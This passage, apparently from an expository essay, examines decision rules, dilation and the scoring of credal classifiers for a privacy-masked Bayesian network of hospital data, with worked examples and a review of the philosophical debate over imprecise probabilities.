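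Γ-maximin also ranks actions without regard to what else is available, whereas E-admissibility can depend on the alternatives. In the example, the biopsy is E-admissible when the only alternative is treating or the only alternative is waiting, but not when both are available. This breaks a common consistency condition, that an option acceptable against each alternative separately is also acceptable against all of them together. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that a rational person who is unsure of the probabilities should aim for robust choices, and that such choices legitimately depend on the context. Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, collects further properties that can distinguish the rules.

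A doctor could combine the two approaches by applying E-admissibility first and then comparing the worst expected costs of the remaining actions. Schervish and colleagues point out that Levi, who developed E-admissibility, also uses it only as a first step and then applies other criteria, such as security, to the actions that remain. In the biopsy example, the combined approach leads to treatment because the first step removes the biopsy. The second step still depends on S, but it compares only actions that are optimal under some network within the intervals.

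Schervish and colleagues prove that no finite collection of bets can guarantee a loss if each bet is preferred to not betting under Γ-maximin, maximality or E-admissibility. If the bets together lost money in every case, then under any distribution in the credal set at least one of them would have a negative expected value, and that bet would not be strictly preferred to not betting under any of the three rules.

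### Paying to avoid free information

A more serious objection to Γ-maximin concerns its use of evidence. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone with a single probability distribution never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding, because they can keep their original choice or switch if the evidence favours another.

Good's result fails for sets of distributions. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) describes two urns, X and Y, with ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, someone draws a marble from it, and a bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The probability of black is exactly 0.5, so the bet has an expected gain of 1.

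Now suppose you can find out which urn the coin selected. If it selected urn X, which could contain anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, the probability of black becomes an interval from 0 to 1. The same happens with urn Y. This widening is called dilation. The bet's worst expected result is now a loss of 1, so a Γ-maximin user declines it and gains nothing. A user who foresees this will pay any amount below 1 to avoid finding out.

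The same can happen with a masked network. Suppose that S = 100 and a missed disease is twice as bad as a needless treatment. The doctor can look at a patient's test result for free or decide without it.

| | P(disease) | Worst expected cost: treat | Worst expected cost: wait | Γ-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the result | 0.100 to 0.433 | 0.900 | 0.867 | Wait |
| Positive | 0.051 to 0.922 | 0.949 | 1.845 | Treat |
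| Negative | 0.003 to 0.517 | 0.997 | 1.033 | Treat |

Either test result widens the interval for the probability of disease, because the published intervals for ill and healthy patients overlap so much that a positive test could even be evidence against the disease. Without the result, the doctor would wait, but after either result the doctor would treat. Seeing the result therefore means treating everyone, which raises the worst expected loss from 0.867 to 0.900, and the doctor would accept an extra loss of up to 0.033 to avoid seeing it. In the hidden network, the same test is valuable because treating only the patients who test positive lowers the expected loss from 0.300 to 0.115.

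A narrower mask removes this problem. At S = 10, the doctor would treat after a positive result and wait after a negative one, and looking at the result would reduce the worst-case expected loss from 0.381 to 0.245.

Bradley and Steele reply to the objection by recommending maximality instead. Under their version of it for successive decisions, a person may pay to avoid free evidence but never has to. For each distribution in the set, maximality permits the best way to use the evidence. By Good's theorem, using the evidence this way is at least as good under that distribution as not looking at it. Not looking therefore can't be better under every distribution, so maximality never rules out looking. Bradley and Steele find the same for E-admissibility.

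Bradley and Steele also argue that no plausible rule can do better than this. Any rule for sets of distributions must violate one of two standard principles of expected utility. Maximality violates the principle that any two options can be ranked. Γ-maximin satisfies it but violates independence, the principle that a preference between two options shouldn't change when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third option. Bradley and Steele cite a theorem by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton to argue that anyone who keeps a complete ranking will sometimes pay to avoid information. If so, the problem comes from always picking one action, and replacing Γ-maximin with another rule that does this would not remove it.

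The objection assumes that the doctor can't control their later choice. A doctor who could commit to waiting, whatever the result, would lose nothing by looking, because the worst expected cost would stay at 0.867. Bradley and Steele reject such plans as a general solution. They compare the situation to that of Odysseus, who knows he will jump overboard when he hears the sirens and so has himself tied to the mast. They argue that a sensible person treats their own future choices as facts to predict.

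Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, agrees that being permitted to look at evidence is only a weak way of valuing it, and proposes a different criterion: whether people treat the probabilities they would have after learning more as those of an expert. Molinari proves that people with sets of probabilities meet this criterion under two principles of deference, whichever decision rule they use. This defends the sets against the charge that they make evidence worthless, but a doctor who follows Γ-maximin would still pay not to see the test result.

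## What makes bounds wide and when a model stops being useful

A doctor can act on the hospital's network only if the bounds are narrow enough, and their width depends heavily on S. The bounds on P(disease | positive) are 0.03 apart at S = 1, 0.27 at S = 10 and 0.87 at S = 100. Even at the same S, one query can have narrow bounds while another has bounds that exclude almost no values. Much of this difference comes from the counts behind the tables.

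### Small counts

The effect of each count is easiest to see in odds. At S = 10, the odds of disease after a positive test are between 0.75 and 2.30. We call the ratio of the upper odds to the lower odds, here 3.07, the spread.

For an entry with count n, the upper end of the imprecise Dirichlet interval is 1 + S/n times the lower end, however many records the row has. The odds of disease after a positive test depend on four counts (30 ill patients, 170 healthy ones, 27 ill patients who tested positive and 17 healthy ones who did), and the spread is the product of their factors:

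(1 + 10/30) × (1 + 10/170) × (1 + 10/27) × (1 + 10/17) = 3.07

The width of a published interval is a poor guide to its effect on such a query.

| Entry | Count n | Width at S = 10 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(positive \| disease) | 27 | 0.250 | 1.37 |
| P(positive \| healthy) | 17 | 0.056 | 1.59 |
| P(negative \| disease) | 3 | 0.250 | 4.33 |
| P(negative \| healthy) | 153 | 0.056 | 1.07 |

The narrow interval for healthy patients with a positive test adds more to the spread than the wide interval for ill ones, because it is based on only 17 patients. Evidence widens the bounds most when it is rare under one of the hypotheses. Only three ill patients tested negative, so a negative result gives a spread of 6.5, twice that of a positive one. If no ill patient had tested negative, the lower bound after a negative result would be zero.

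A large spread can still give narrow bounds on the probability. After a negative test, P(disease) is between 0.014 and 0.083, which is precise enough for most decisions. For a given spread R, the bounds are widest when centred on 1/2, where their width is (√R − 1)/(√R + 1). For R = 6.5, this width is 0.44.

### Sparse rows and long chains

In the earlier example where the test result also depends on a drug, two of the three ill patients who took it tested positive. Suppose that a tenth of the healthy patients took it, the same share as among the ill ones, and that two of those 17 tested positive. At S = 10, a positive test gives these bounds on P(disease):

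- 0.423 to 0.707 for patients who don't take the drug
- 0.055 to 0.746 for patients who do

Both come from the same release. The second answer uses two entries with a count of 2, each with a factor of 6.

Rocchi and colleagues write that S = 1 or S = 10 already strikes a reasonable balance between privacy and usefulness, and that a little added uncertainty still allows precise inferences. They measured the privacy but not the width of any query's bounds. The claim is plausible for S = 1 but doubtful for S = 10 in the denser networks in their experiments. With 1,250 records, a three-valued variable with four three-valued parents averages about 5 records per entry. At S = 10, the factor for such an entry is 3. If the disease is one of the parents, observing the variable brings in at least two entries, which together multiply the spread by 9.

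Predicting along a chain of arrows widens the bounds less than adding evidence does. Suppose a chain of yes/no variables starts at the disease, and every later variable has the same two intervals as the test. The probability of "yes" is between 0.177 and 0.298 after one arrow, and between 0.220 and 0.534 after five. The bounds keep widening but level off at 0.225 and 0.667, because each arrow passes on only part of the uncertainty before it.

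### A second test

Suppose the doctor can order a second test with the same tables as the first, and the two results are independent given the disease.

| Results | Hidden network | Bounds at S = 10 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150 | 0.143 to 0.190 | 1.4 |
| One positive | 0.614 | 0.429 to 0.697 | 3.1 |
| Two positive | 0.935 | 0.771 to 0.958 | 6.7 |
| One positive, one negative | 0.150 | 0.058 to 0.468 | 14.2 |

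Each result multiplies the spread by a factor above 1, so on this scale more evidence always increases uncertainty. The second positive result still settles the decision if the two mistakes are equally bad, because it multiplies the lower odds by 4.5, which moves the whole interval above the threshold of 0.5.

Conflicting results move the odds in opposite directions, but their uncertainties don't cancel. In the hidden network, one positive and one negative result return the probability to exactly 0.15, its value before any test, but the bounds are then about nine times as wide as they were at the start. If four such tests gave two positive and two negative results, the hidden network's probability would again be 0.15, but the bounds would be 0.023 and 0.767.

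Conflicting evidence can still be enough for a decision. If a missed disease and a needless treatment are equally bad, the doctor should treat only when the probability of disease is above 0.5. The whole interval, 0.058 to 0.468, is below that threshold, so the doctor should wait. If a missed disease is four times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.2, which is inside the interval, so the bounds don't determine whether to treat.

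Some of this width comes from treating the two tests' tables as unrelated. The lower bound of 0.058 assumes that the first test detects 67.5% of ill patients and the second 92.5%. If both are runs of the same test and the hospital states that they share one table, the bounds narrow to 0.083 and 0.376. For two positive results, sharing a table makes no difference, because each bound already uses the same end points for both tests.

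### When any result widens the bounds

The bet on the two urns was a case of dilation. Learning the value of a variable dilates the probability of an event if, whatever the value, the new interval contains the old one and is wider. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, studied when this happens. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe it as a uniform loss of precision.

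Two coins are enough to produce it. The first is fair, and the second lands heads with an unknown probability q between 0 and 1. Someone tosses both and tells you only whether they match. Before you hear this, the probability that the fair coin shows heads is exactly 1/2. The coins match with probability q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2, and both show heads with probability q/2. Therefore

P(fair coin heads | match) = (q/2)/(1/2) = q

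If the coins match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is q, the other coin's unknown probability of heads. If they don't match, it is 1 − q. Either way, the precise probability of 1/2 widens to the vacuous interval from 0 to 1.

The three prisoners puzzle from Cozman and Mauá's tutorial works the same way. When the guard names prisoner 2, prisoner 1's probability of dying goes from exactly 1/3 to anywhere between 0 and 1/2. If the guard names prisoner 3 instead, the probability is (1 − g)/(2 − g), where g is again the chance that the guard names prisoner 2 when he has a choice. The range is the same, so prisoner 1's probability becomes less precise whichever name he hears.

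In the hospital's network, the test dilates P(disease) exactly when the published intervals for ill and healthy patients overlap. If they don't overlap, a given result counts either for the disease in every allowed network or against it in every one, and a negative result can't raise the upper bound. With the hospital's counts, the intervals start to overlap at S = 54.7, and they overlapped at S = 100, where the doctor would pay not to see the result. A hospital can check for overlap before it publishes.

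### Scoring answers with more than one option

Most evidence on how useful such models are comes from classification, which means predicting one variable (the class) from others (the features). Naive Bayes is a Bayesian network whose only arrows go from the class to each feature, as in the network with two tests. Marco Zaffalon's naive credal classifier has the same graph but uses a set of priors, as the imprecise Dirichlet model does. It returns every class that the maximality rule keeps.

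Corani and Zaffalon describe such a classifier's performance with four numbers:

- determinacy, the share of cases in which it returns a single class
- single-accuracy, how often that class is right
- set-accuracy, how often a set of several classes contains the right one
- the average size of those sets

With only two classes, a set of both is always right, so the last two numbers tell us nothing.

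We need a single score to compare a credal classifier with an ordinary one. Discounted accuracy gives a set of k classes 1/k points if it contains the right class and no points otherwise. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2011) derive this rule from a betting game in *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers*. The house accepts bets only on single classes and pays 1 for a correct bet. A player left with k classes can pick one at random, which wins 1/k on average whichever of them is right. No other strategy guarantees a higher average, so 1/k is a fair score for the set.

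Their objection to the rule involves two physicians and two possible diagnoses. One physician always answers "either", and the other guesses at random. Both score 1/2, although the first is open about not knowing. Anyone who dislikes risk will prefer the first physician, who earns 1/2 every time while the other earns 0 or 1. Zaffalon and colleagues therefore apply a concave utility function to the discounted accuracy x. Corani and Antonucci (2012), in *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients*, use two versions, named after the percentage of a full point that a correct set of two classes earns:

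- u65 = 1.6x − 0.6x²
- u80 = 2.2x − 1.2x²

A set of three classes that includes the true one scores 0.47 under u65 and 0.60 under u80. A single class scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong under both, so an ordinary classifier's average score is its accuracy. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), in *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, used such scores to compare credal and ordinary classifiers extensively. *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2020) calls u80 a common choice.

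We can score the hospital's one-test network on its own 200 patients, with "ill" and "healthy" as the classes.

| | Determinacy | Single-accuracy | Discounted accuracy | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden network | 100% | 90% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| S = 1 | 100% | 90% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| S = 10 | 78% | 98% | 0.875 | 0.908 | 0.941 |
| S = 100 | 0% | – | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.800 |
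| Always "healthy" | 100% | 85% | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |

At S = 10, the network classifies the 156 patients with a negative test as healthy, which is right for 153 of them, and returns both classes for the 44 with a positive test. Whether this is better than the hidden network depends on the score. At S = 100, it returns both classes for everyone, which is worse by all three scores than ignoring the test and calling every patient healthy. If the user leaves out the test result, the credal network also classifies every patient as healthy at S = 100, because P(disease) is then at most 0.433.

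For this task, the network classifies every patient up to S = 5. From S = 6 it can't classify those who test positive, and from S = 96 it can't classify anyone. These limits are based on 200 patients and would be higher with more.

The extra credit for indecision should depend on how many cases are judged together. Zaffalon and colleagues compared the physician who always answers "either" with the one who guesses, over a series of cases with utility depending on the total. Beyond a certain number of cases, the first physician's advantage shrinks towards zero because the guesser's luck averages out. A single patient therefore has more reason to prefer u80 to discounted accuracy than a hospital that counts its errors over a year.

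In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025) propose a metric that lets the user set the trade-off between accuracy and precision. It applies to credal classifiers as well as to models that output a single distribution. They tested it on several kinds of image classifier.

### Precise classifiers on the difficult cases

If a credal classifier abstains for good reason, an ordinary classifier should do badly on the same cases. In 2008 Corani and Zaffalon tested this on 18 data sets, after deleting 5% of the feature values at random. They ran two versions of a credal classifier called NCC2, one that assumes values are missing at random and one that allows for every way of filling them in. Corani and Antonucci ran a similar test on 40 data sets with two classifiers that average over several networks, and varied the prior over those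 networks. In the table, "abstains" means the credal classifier returns more than one class.

| Credal classifier | Abstains | Precise accuracy where it doesn't | Precise accuracy where it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCC2, values missing at random | 9% | 83.2% | 48.4% |
| NCC2, any missing values | 67% | 92.2% | 74.2% |
| Bayesian averaging | 6% | 83% | 52% |
| Compression-based averaging | 1% | 82% | 47% |

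In every data set Corani and Zaffalon tested, the precise classifier was much less accurate on the cases where the credal one abstained. Corani and Mignatti (2014), in *Credal Model Averaging for classification*, predicted where Alpine marmots dig their burrows and found that ordinary Bayesian model averaging did almost no better than random guessing on the cases where the credal version abstained.

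An ordinary classifier can also recognise difficult cases, because its probabilities for them are close to 1/2. Mortier and colleagues (2021) obtain set-valued answers by choosing the set with the highest expected utility under a single distribution. Under u65, the hospital's hidden network would return both classes after a positive test, because that has an expected utility of 0.65, compared with 0.614 for returning only the more probable class. Credal classifiers are worth the extra effort only if they also find difficult cases that precise probabilities do not reveal.

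Corani and Zaffalon provide some evidence that they do. On the spect data set, which has two classes and only 67 training records, NCC2 abstained whenever naive Bayes gave its preferred class a probability below 75%. Naive Bayes was no better than a coin toss on those cases, even when its probability was 70% or more. NCC2 also abstained on some cases where naive Bayes was over 85% confident, and naive Bayes did badly on those too. On a larger data set, spambase, NCC2 gave a single answer for about 40% of the cases where naive Bayes gave its preferred class a probability of only 50% to 55%. The two methods therefore don't abstain on the same cases.

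When a credal classifier abstains, a precise classifier that is right only about half the time can still do better than a random choice from the credal classifier's set. In Corani and Antonucci's experiments, the credal version of Bayesian averaging returned 2.3 classes on average when it abstained, and the right class was among them 90% of the time. Picking one of them at random would be right about 39% of the time, while the precise classifier was right in 52% of these cases. The precise classifier therefore scores higher on discounted accuracy, the two are about level on u65, and the credal classifier scores higher on u80. These figures are rough because they use averages over all the data sets. The credal version of compression-based averaging returned two classes with 95% set-accuracy, so it is level with the precise classifier on discounted accuracy and ahead on the other two scores.

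Zaffalon and colleagues trained both naive classifiers on small samples from a chess endgame data set with two classes and 36 features.

| Training records | Naive credal classifier gives one answer | Naive Bayes accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 59% |
| 15 | 25% | 60% |
| 50 | 60% | 62% |
| 150 | 85% | 59% |

With two classes, the credal classifier scores higher exactly when the precise classifier's accuracy, on the cases where the credal one returns both classes, is below the credit for returning both. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) At a credit of 0.65, the credal classifier scored slightly higher than naive Bayes, but at 0.60 it would have scored slightly lower.

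Wider sets lead to more unnecessary abstention. The version of NCC2 that allows for any missing values abstained on two thirds of the cases, although naive Bayes got 74% of those right. Its sets contained six classes on average, on data sets that had 8.8. Corani and Zaffalon acknowledge an excess of caution here, because the values were missing in a much simpler way than the classifier allowed for. They identify three causes of indecision:

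- few training records, as in the glass data set, with about 100 records for seven classes
- many features, between 40 and 60 in several data sets
- features with many categories

The same conditions make naive Bayes overfit. Corani and Zaffalon suggest that precise classifiers then become unreliable and credal classifiers become too cautious.

A hospital that raises S to protect privacy also makes its network's bounds wider than the lack of data justifies. These experiments therefore support abstaining when S is small, because the width then reflects how little data there is. They don't show that a precise classifier would do badly on the cases where a masked network abstains at S = 10 or S = 100.

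*Credal Discrete Classifier*, a 2025 paper, applies the idea to a classifier that divides inputs into a finite number of profiles and estimates how common each profile is in each class. The paper represents the uncertainty in these estimates with belief functions, which lead to intervals for the expected loss and to sets of classes. The resulting classifier often matched or outperformed precise classifiers on several benchmarks.

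### When abstaining pays

The value of an "I don't know" depends on what the user can do next. Let a wrong answer cost 1, and let f be the full cost of the fallback, including its fee and its own errors. For a group of cases that the precise model gets right with probability q, the fallback is worthwhile if

f < 1 − q

In the first row of the table of precise accuracies, the precise classifier was wrong on 17% of the cases where NCC2 gave a single answer and 52% of those where NCC2 abstained. If a wrong answer costs 1, an expert is worth consulting on every case when their full cost is below 0.17, only where NCC2 abstains when it is between 0.17 and 0.52, and on no cases when it is above 0.52. For two classes, u65 is equivalent to a fallback that costs 0.35, and u80 to one that costs 0.20. A user who knows the fallback's actual cost can use that instead.

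For the patient with one positive result, the second test is a good fallback. At S = 10, with a loss of 1 for either mistake, the first result leaves the decision open, but the second settles it. The choice is to treat if the second result is positive and to wait if it is negative. Under the hidden network, this plan lowers the expected loss from 0.386, for treating at once, to 0.100.

The doctor can't see the hidden network but can bound the benefit. Let p be the probability of disease after the first result, and a and b the second test's probabilities of a positive result in ill and healthy patients. Compared with treating at once, the plan saves

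(1 − p)(1 − b) − p(1 − a)

This is smallest at p = 0.697, a = 0.675 and b = 0.150, where it equals 0.031. The saving compared with waiting is at least 0.204. A second test that costs less than 0.031 is therefore worth ordering under every network within the intervals.

The same fallback fails at S = 100. Two positive results give bounds of 0.025 and 0.995, wider than the bounds of 0.051 and 0.922 after one, because each positive result could be evidence against the disease. More tests of the same kind would widen the bounds further, so the doctor needs evidence from outside the network, such as a biopsy or a specialist's opinion.

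## What an "I don't know" answer means

The reason the interval is wide determines where the doctor should look for more evidence. At S = 10, the bounds on P(disease | positive) are 0.429 and 0.697, so a doctor who considers the two mistakes equally bad gets "I don't know". Four different situations could produce these bounds, or nearly the same ones.

### Four sources of the same interval

A small clinic might have too little data to give a definite answer. Suppose it has 20 patients. Three are ill and all test positive, as do two of the 17 healthy patients. At S = 1, a normal choice for expressing ignorance, the clinic's bounds on the probability of illness given a positive test are 0.429 and 0.679.

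The interval could also come from sources that disagree. If a large study in one region finds 0.429 and an equally large one elsewhere finds 0.697, a credal set that includes both also contains every value between them. The interval could also come from running a poor outer algorithm on a network whose exact bounds are much narrower, such as the hospital's network at S = 1, where they are 0.592 and 0.624. In the running example, the hospital widened the interval on purpose.

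| Source of the width | Who has a sharper answer | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Nobody | More patients |
| Disagreeing sources | Each source, but they differ | Finding out why they differ |
| Loose algorithm | Anyone with a better algorithm | A tighter method or more computing time |
| Masking | The hospital | A smaller S, or evidence from elsewhere |

With masking, "I don't know" means the hospital has not disclosed the answer. The hospital itself knows that 27 of its 44 patients with a positive test are ill.

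Scarce data and the mask can also both widen the same interval. With S = 2, the larger of the two values that Walley suggested for statistical use, the hospital's bounds would be 0.571 and 0.633. By that standard, scarce data account for less than a quarter of the interval's width at S = 10, and the mask accounts for the rest.

An interval can be wide even when there is plenty of evidence. Walley tentatively suggested reading the width as a measure of how little evidence there is, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this measure fails when evidence conflicts. If one reliable witness reports that a coin favours heads and another reports that it favours tails, the interval is wide despite their evidence. Masking is a more extreme case, because the hospital can make the interval as wide as it likes without losing any records.

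### One half, the midpoint and a distribution

An interval around 0.5 differs from a probability of 0.5. If a missed disease and a needless treatment are equally bad, someone who thinks illness and health are equally likely is indifferent between treating and waiting, and any small change in the losses breaks the tie. If a missed disease is 10% worse, the threshold for treating falls to 0.476 and treatment becomes the better choice. A user who has only the interval from 0.429 to 0.697 still cannot decide, because the interval also contains 0.476. The philosopher Mark Kaplan describes this as the difference between being indifferent and being undecided.

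Using the midpoint, 0.563, would settle the decision in favour of treatment, but nothing in the release makes it a better choice than any other value in the interval. The midpoint also depends on whether the interval is expressed in probabilities or odds. The odds of disease are between 0.75 and 2.30, and their midpoint corresponds to a probability of 0.604.

A probability distribution over the interval would contain more information than the interval does. For example, a user who considers all values between 0.429 and 0.697 equally likely would conclude that the hidden network's answer has a 73% probability of being above 0.5. If the user considers all values of the odds equally likely, the figure is 84%. The interval supports neither figure. Such a distribution also removes the indecision, because averaging over it gives a single probability of disease. Using one is reasonable if the user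 has evidence for it, such as other studies of the same test, but that evidence has to come from outside the release.

### Levi, Walley and Joyce on indeterminacy

Philosophers have long disagreed about what a set of probabilities represents. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, distinguishes two readings, an ambiguity he had pointed out in 1974. On what he calls the black box reading, a person has one exact probability but can't identify it, and the set lists the candidates. On his own reading, there is no exact probability to find, and the set contains every distribution that the person considers permissible for calculating expected utilities. Levi calls the first condition imprecision and the second indeterminacy, and he holds that even a superhuman reasoner's probabilities should sometimes be indeterminate.

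The two readings permit different choices. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, imagines someone who can stay out or take one of two gambles on opposite sides of a question. Each gamble wins 55 if its side is right and loses 45 if not. If the first side has probability x, the gambles have expected gains of 100x − 45 and 55 − 100x, and at least one of these is positive for every x. Someone with a single unknown probability therefore can't consistently prefer to stay out both times when each gamble is offered alone, but someone with indeterminate probabilities can.

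For a masked network, the black box reading is right in an important respect, because the hospital holds a single number. Suppose two patients have tested positive. The doctor can choose between treatment and the biopsy for the first patient, and between waiting and the biopsy for the second. The biopsy has a fixed loss of 0.55. Treatment is better than the biopsy if p, the probability of disease, is above 0.45, and waiting is better if p is below 0.55. For each patient, the biopsy is the better choice under some network within the intervals, but no single network makes it the better choice for both. If the doctor chooses the biopsy for both, at least one of those choices must be wrong under the hidden network.

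It doesn't follow that the user has an exact probability too. Levi discusses Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The urn contains a definite number of black balls, but Levi thinks a rational person can regard every probability of drawing black from 0 to 2/3 as permissible. Similarly, the published intervals limit what the hidden answer from the hospital's network can be, but the user may have no good reason to consider one possible value more likely than another.

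In his 1991 book on imprecise probabilities, Walley distinguishes indeterminacy from incompleteness. Someone with little evidence about a claim should have indeterminate beliefs about it, which he regards as the most important reason for imprecise models. A model can also be imprecise because it is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out part of what a person believes, and Walley thinks most models are incomplete. The hospital's release is incomplete too, since it deliberately leaves out most of what the hospital knows about its patients.

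Suppose you have seen one coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and know nothing about a second coin. If you had to give each coin a single probability of heads, you would give both 0.5. James Joyce argued in 2005 that this conflates the balance of the evidence with its weight, and that incomplete evidence calls for a set of probabilities instead of an even split. He defended sets of probabilities again in 2010.

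Defenders of exact probabilities reply that the two beliefs differ in how easily they change. With a uniform prior over the coin's bias, one toss that lands heads raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.67 for the unknown coin, but only to 0.505 for a coin that has already landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this captures the difference in weight but gives no reason to prefer a bet on the well-tested coin, as many people do.

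Joyce's argument can apply to the user, whose evidence shows only that the answer lies between 0.429 and 0.697, but not to the hospital, which can calculate the exact answer, 0.614, from its records.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. Two people with the same evidence may have different ones, but neither can have an interval. He argues as follows:

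1. Someone offers you two bets on a claim H, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. You know that both offers are coming, you care only about money, and your opinion of H doesn't change in between.
2. Accepting both bets gains $5 for certain, so refusing both is worse than accepting both whatever happens. No perfectly rational person would refuse both.
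3. A person with a single probability never does. Bet A is worth taking if the probability of H is below 0.6, and bet B if it is above 0.4, so every probability favours at least one of them.
4. Suppose your probability is the interval from 0.1 to 0.8. Each bet is then good under some probabilities in the interval and bad under others. Under most decision rules you may refuse either bet, and therefore both.
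5. No acceptable rule for intervals forbids this.

Most of the paper is about the last step. Elga argues against a rule requiring people to bet according to the midpoint of the interval, because evidence too vague to justify an exact probability is also too vague to justify exact betting odds. Sarah Moss found, and Elga later acknowledged, that someone who follows this rule may also bet in ways that fit no single probability. The midpoints in the hospital's network are inconsistent in this way. The midpoint is 0.136 for "ill and positive" and 0.238 for "positive". Their ratio is 0.574, but the midpoint for P(disease | positive) is 0.563.

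Other rules connect the second choice to the first. Under one such rule, refusing bet A narrows your interval to 0.6 to 0.8, the probabilities that justify the refusal, so you then accept bet B. Elga objects that your choice is not evidence about H. By the same rule, putting on a raincoat should make you more confident that it will rain.

You could also keep your beliefs and plan to accept bet B after refusing bet A, or say that refusing both bets is irrational even though each refusal is acceptable on its own. Elga argues against both proposals by comparing a person who has refused bet A with one who was never offered it. Bet B has the same consequences for both, and both care only about money, so he concludes that rationality can't require different choices from them.

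### Replies to the argument

With Elga's numbers, this problem doesn't arise for the hospital's interval, because its lower end, 0.429, is above 0.4 and bet B is therefore good under every network. The problem does arise if the prize is $12 instead of $15. Let H be the hypothesis that a patient with a positive test is ill. Bet A is then worth taking if the probability of H is below 0.545, and bet B if it is above 0.455. Both thresholds lie inside the interval from 0.429 to 0.697, so neither bet is good under every network, even though accepting both gains $2 for certain.

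One reply is that Γ-maximin does forbid refusing both bets, if the person looks ahead. A Γ-maximin user who has accepted bet A will also accept bet B, because this changes the worst expected result from a loss of $3.34 to a certain gain of $2. A user who has refused bet A will also refuse bet B, because its worst expected result is a loss of $0.57. The first choice is therefore between gaining $2 and gaining nothing, so the user accepts both bets. Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that this rule escapes his argument, but notes that it sometimes makes people pay to avoid information.

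Other replies reject the second step. Levi had already accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. Bradley and Steele (*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, 2014) argue that people with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions, and defend rules that permit, but don't require, refusing both bets. They add that Elga's argument would also rule out goods that nobody can rank against each other, which seems too strong. Chandler (*Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*) argues that Elga hasn't established his principle about sequences, and that exact probabilities have serious trouble representing agnosticism. Moss (*Credal Dilemmas*, 2014) even treats such sequences as evidence for imprecise beliefs, because our intuitions about rational choice are so complicated.

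I find the second step convincing for someone who sees both offers in advance, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Elga's. It shows that people should compare whole plans where they can, but not that they must have an exact probability before doing so.

### When someone else chose the width

Elga's argument is about what a rational person believes, so it doesn't count against publishing intervals. A user who agrees with Elga can combine the hospital's interval with other knowledge of the test and settle on a personal probability of 0.6, even though the hospital released only the bounds.

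But the two bets show how a user of a masked network can go wrong by treating each "I don't know" as a reason to decline. The hidden network gives the same answer every time a question is repeated. Under that answer, bet B has an expected gain of $3.50 and bet A an expected loss of $1.50. A user who declines both bets gets nothing, although accepting both would have gained $2 whatever the hidden answer was.

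The remedy is to decide on both bets together. The four possible plans have expected gains of 0 for refusing both, 12 − 22p for accepting only bet A, 22p − 10 for accepting only bet B, and 2 for accepting both. Refusing both is not the best plan at any p, so E-admissibility excludes it. Each of the other three is best somewhere in the interval. A hospital department can do the same by setting one policy for all patients with a positive test instead of deciding case by case.

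Masking also gives users a reason for caution that Elga's example lacks. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, in an analysis of Ellsberg's urn, suggest that people avoid bets with unknown odds because, in ordinary life, whoever offers a bet probably knows something they don't. With a masked network, someone certainly knows more than the user. If the hospital offered only bet A, a user who accepted it would lose $1.50 on average. It is therefore sensible to decline a single offer from someone who may know the hidden answer, though not to decline both offers in Elga's example.

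### Correct answers and useful ones

Rocchi and colleagues promise correct responses, which noisy networks can't guarantee. They count a response as correct if it is an interval that contains the hidden network's answer. This standard is too easy to meet. If the hospital set every parameter's interval to [0, 1], it would publish only the graph, and every query about a single variable would get the answer "between 0 and 1", which is correct but useless.

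Such an interval can make good evidence useless. Suppose the hospital published the vacuous interval [0, 1] for P(disease) but the exact table for the test. After a positive result, a prior probability of 0 would still be 0 and a prior of 1 would still be 1, so the bounds would remain 0 and 1 however accurate the test was. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and Walley accepts it as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance.

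A fairer test is to ask both kinds of network a question with a definite answer. In the hidden network, P(disease | positive) is 0.614, which is above 0.5 and above 0.2, the threshold when a missed disease is four times as bad as a needless treatment. We can calculate how often Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 would leave the answer on the right side of each threshold.

| Question | Credal network, S = 10 | Noisy network, ε = 0.1 |
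|---|---|---|
| Is it above 0.5? | Always "I don't know" | Right in about 72% of releases |
| Is it above 0.2? | Always right | Right in about 94% of releases |

On the second question the credal network is plainly better. On the first, the result depends on how much an "I don't know" is worth. If it earns 0.65 of a correct answer, as under u65, the noisy network does better on average. If it earns 0.80, as under u80, the credal network does. The credal network has the further advantage that its user knows when it has failed to settle the question. (The comparison leaves out privacy, and there is no reason to think that S = 10 and ε = 0.1 protect patients equally well.)

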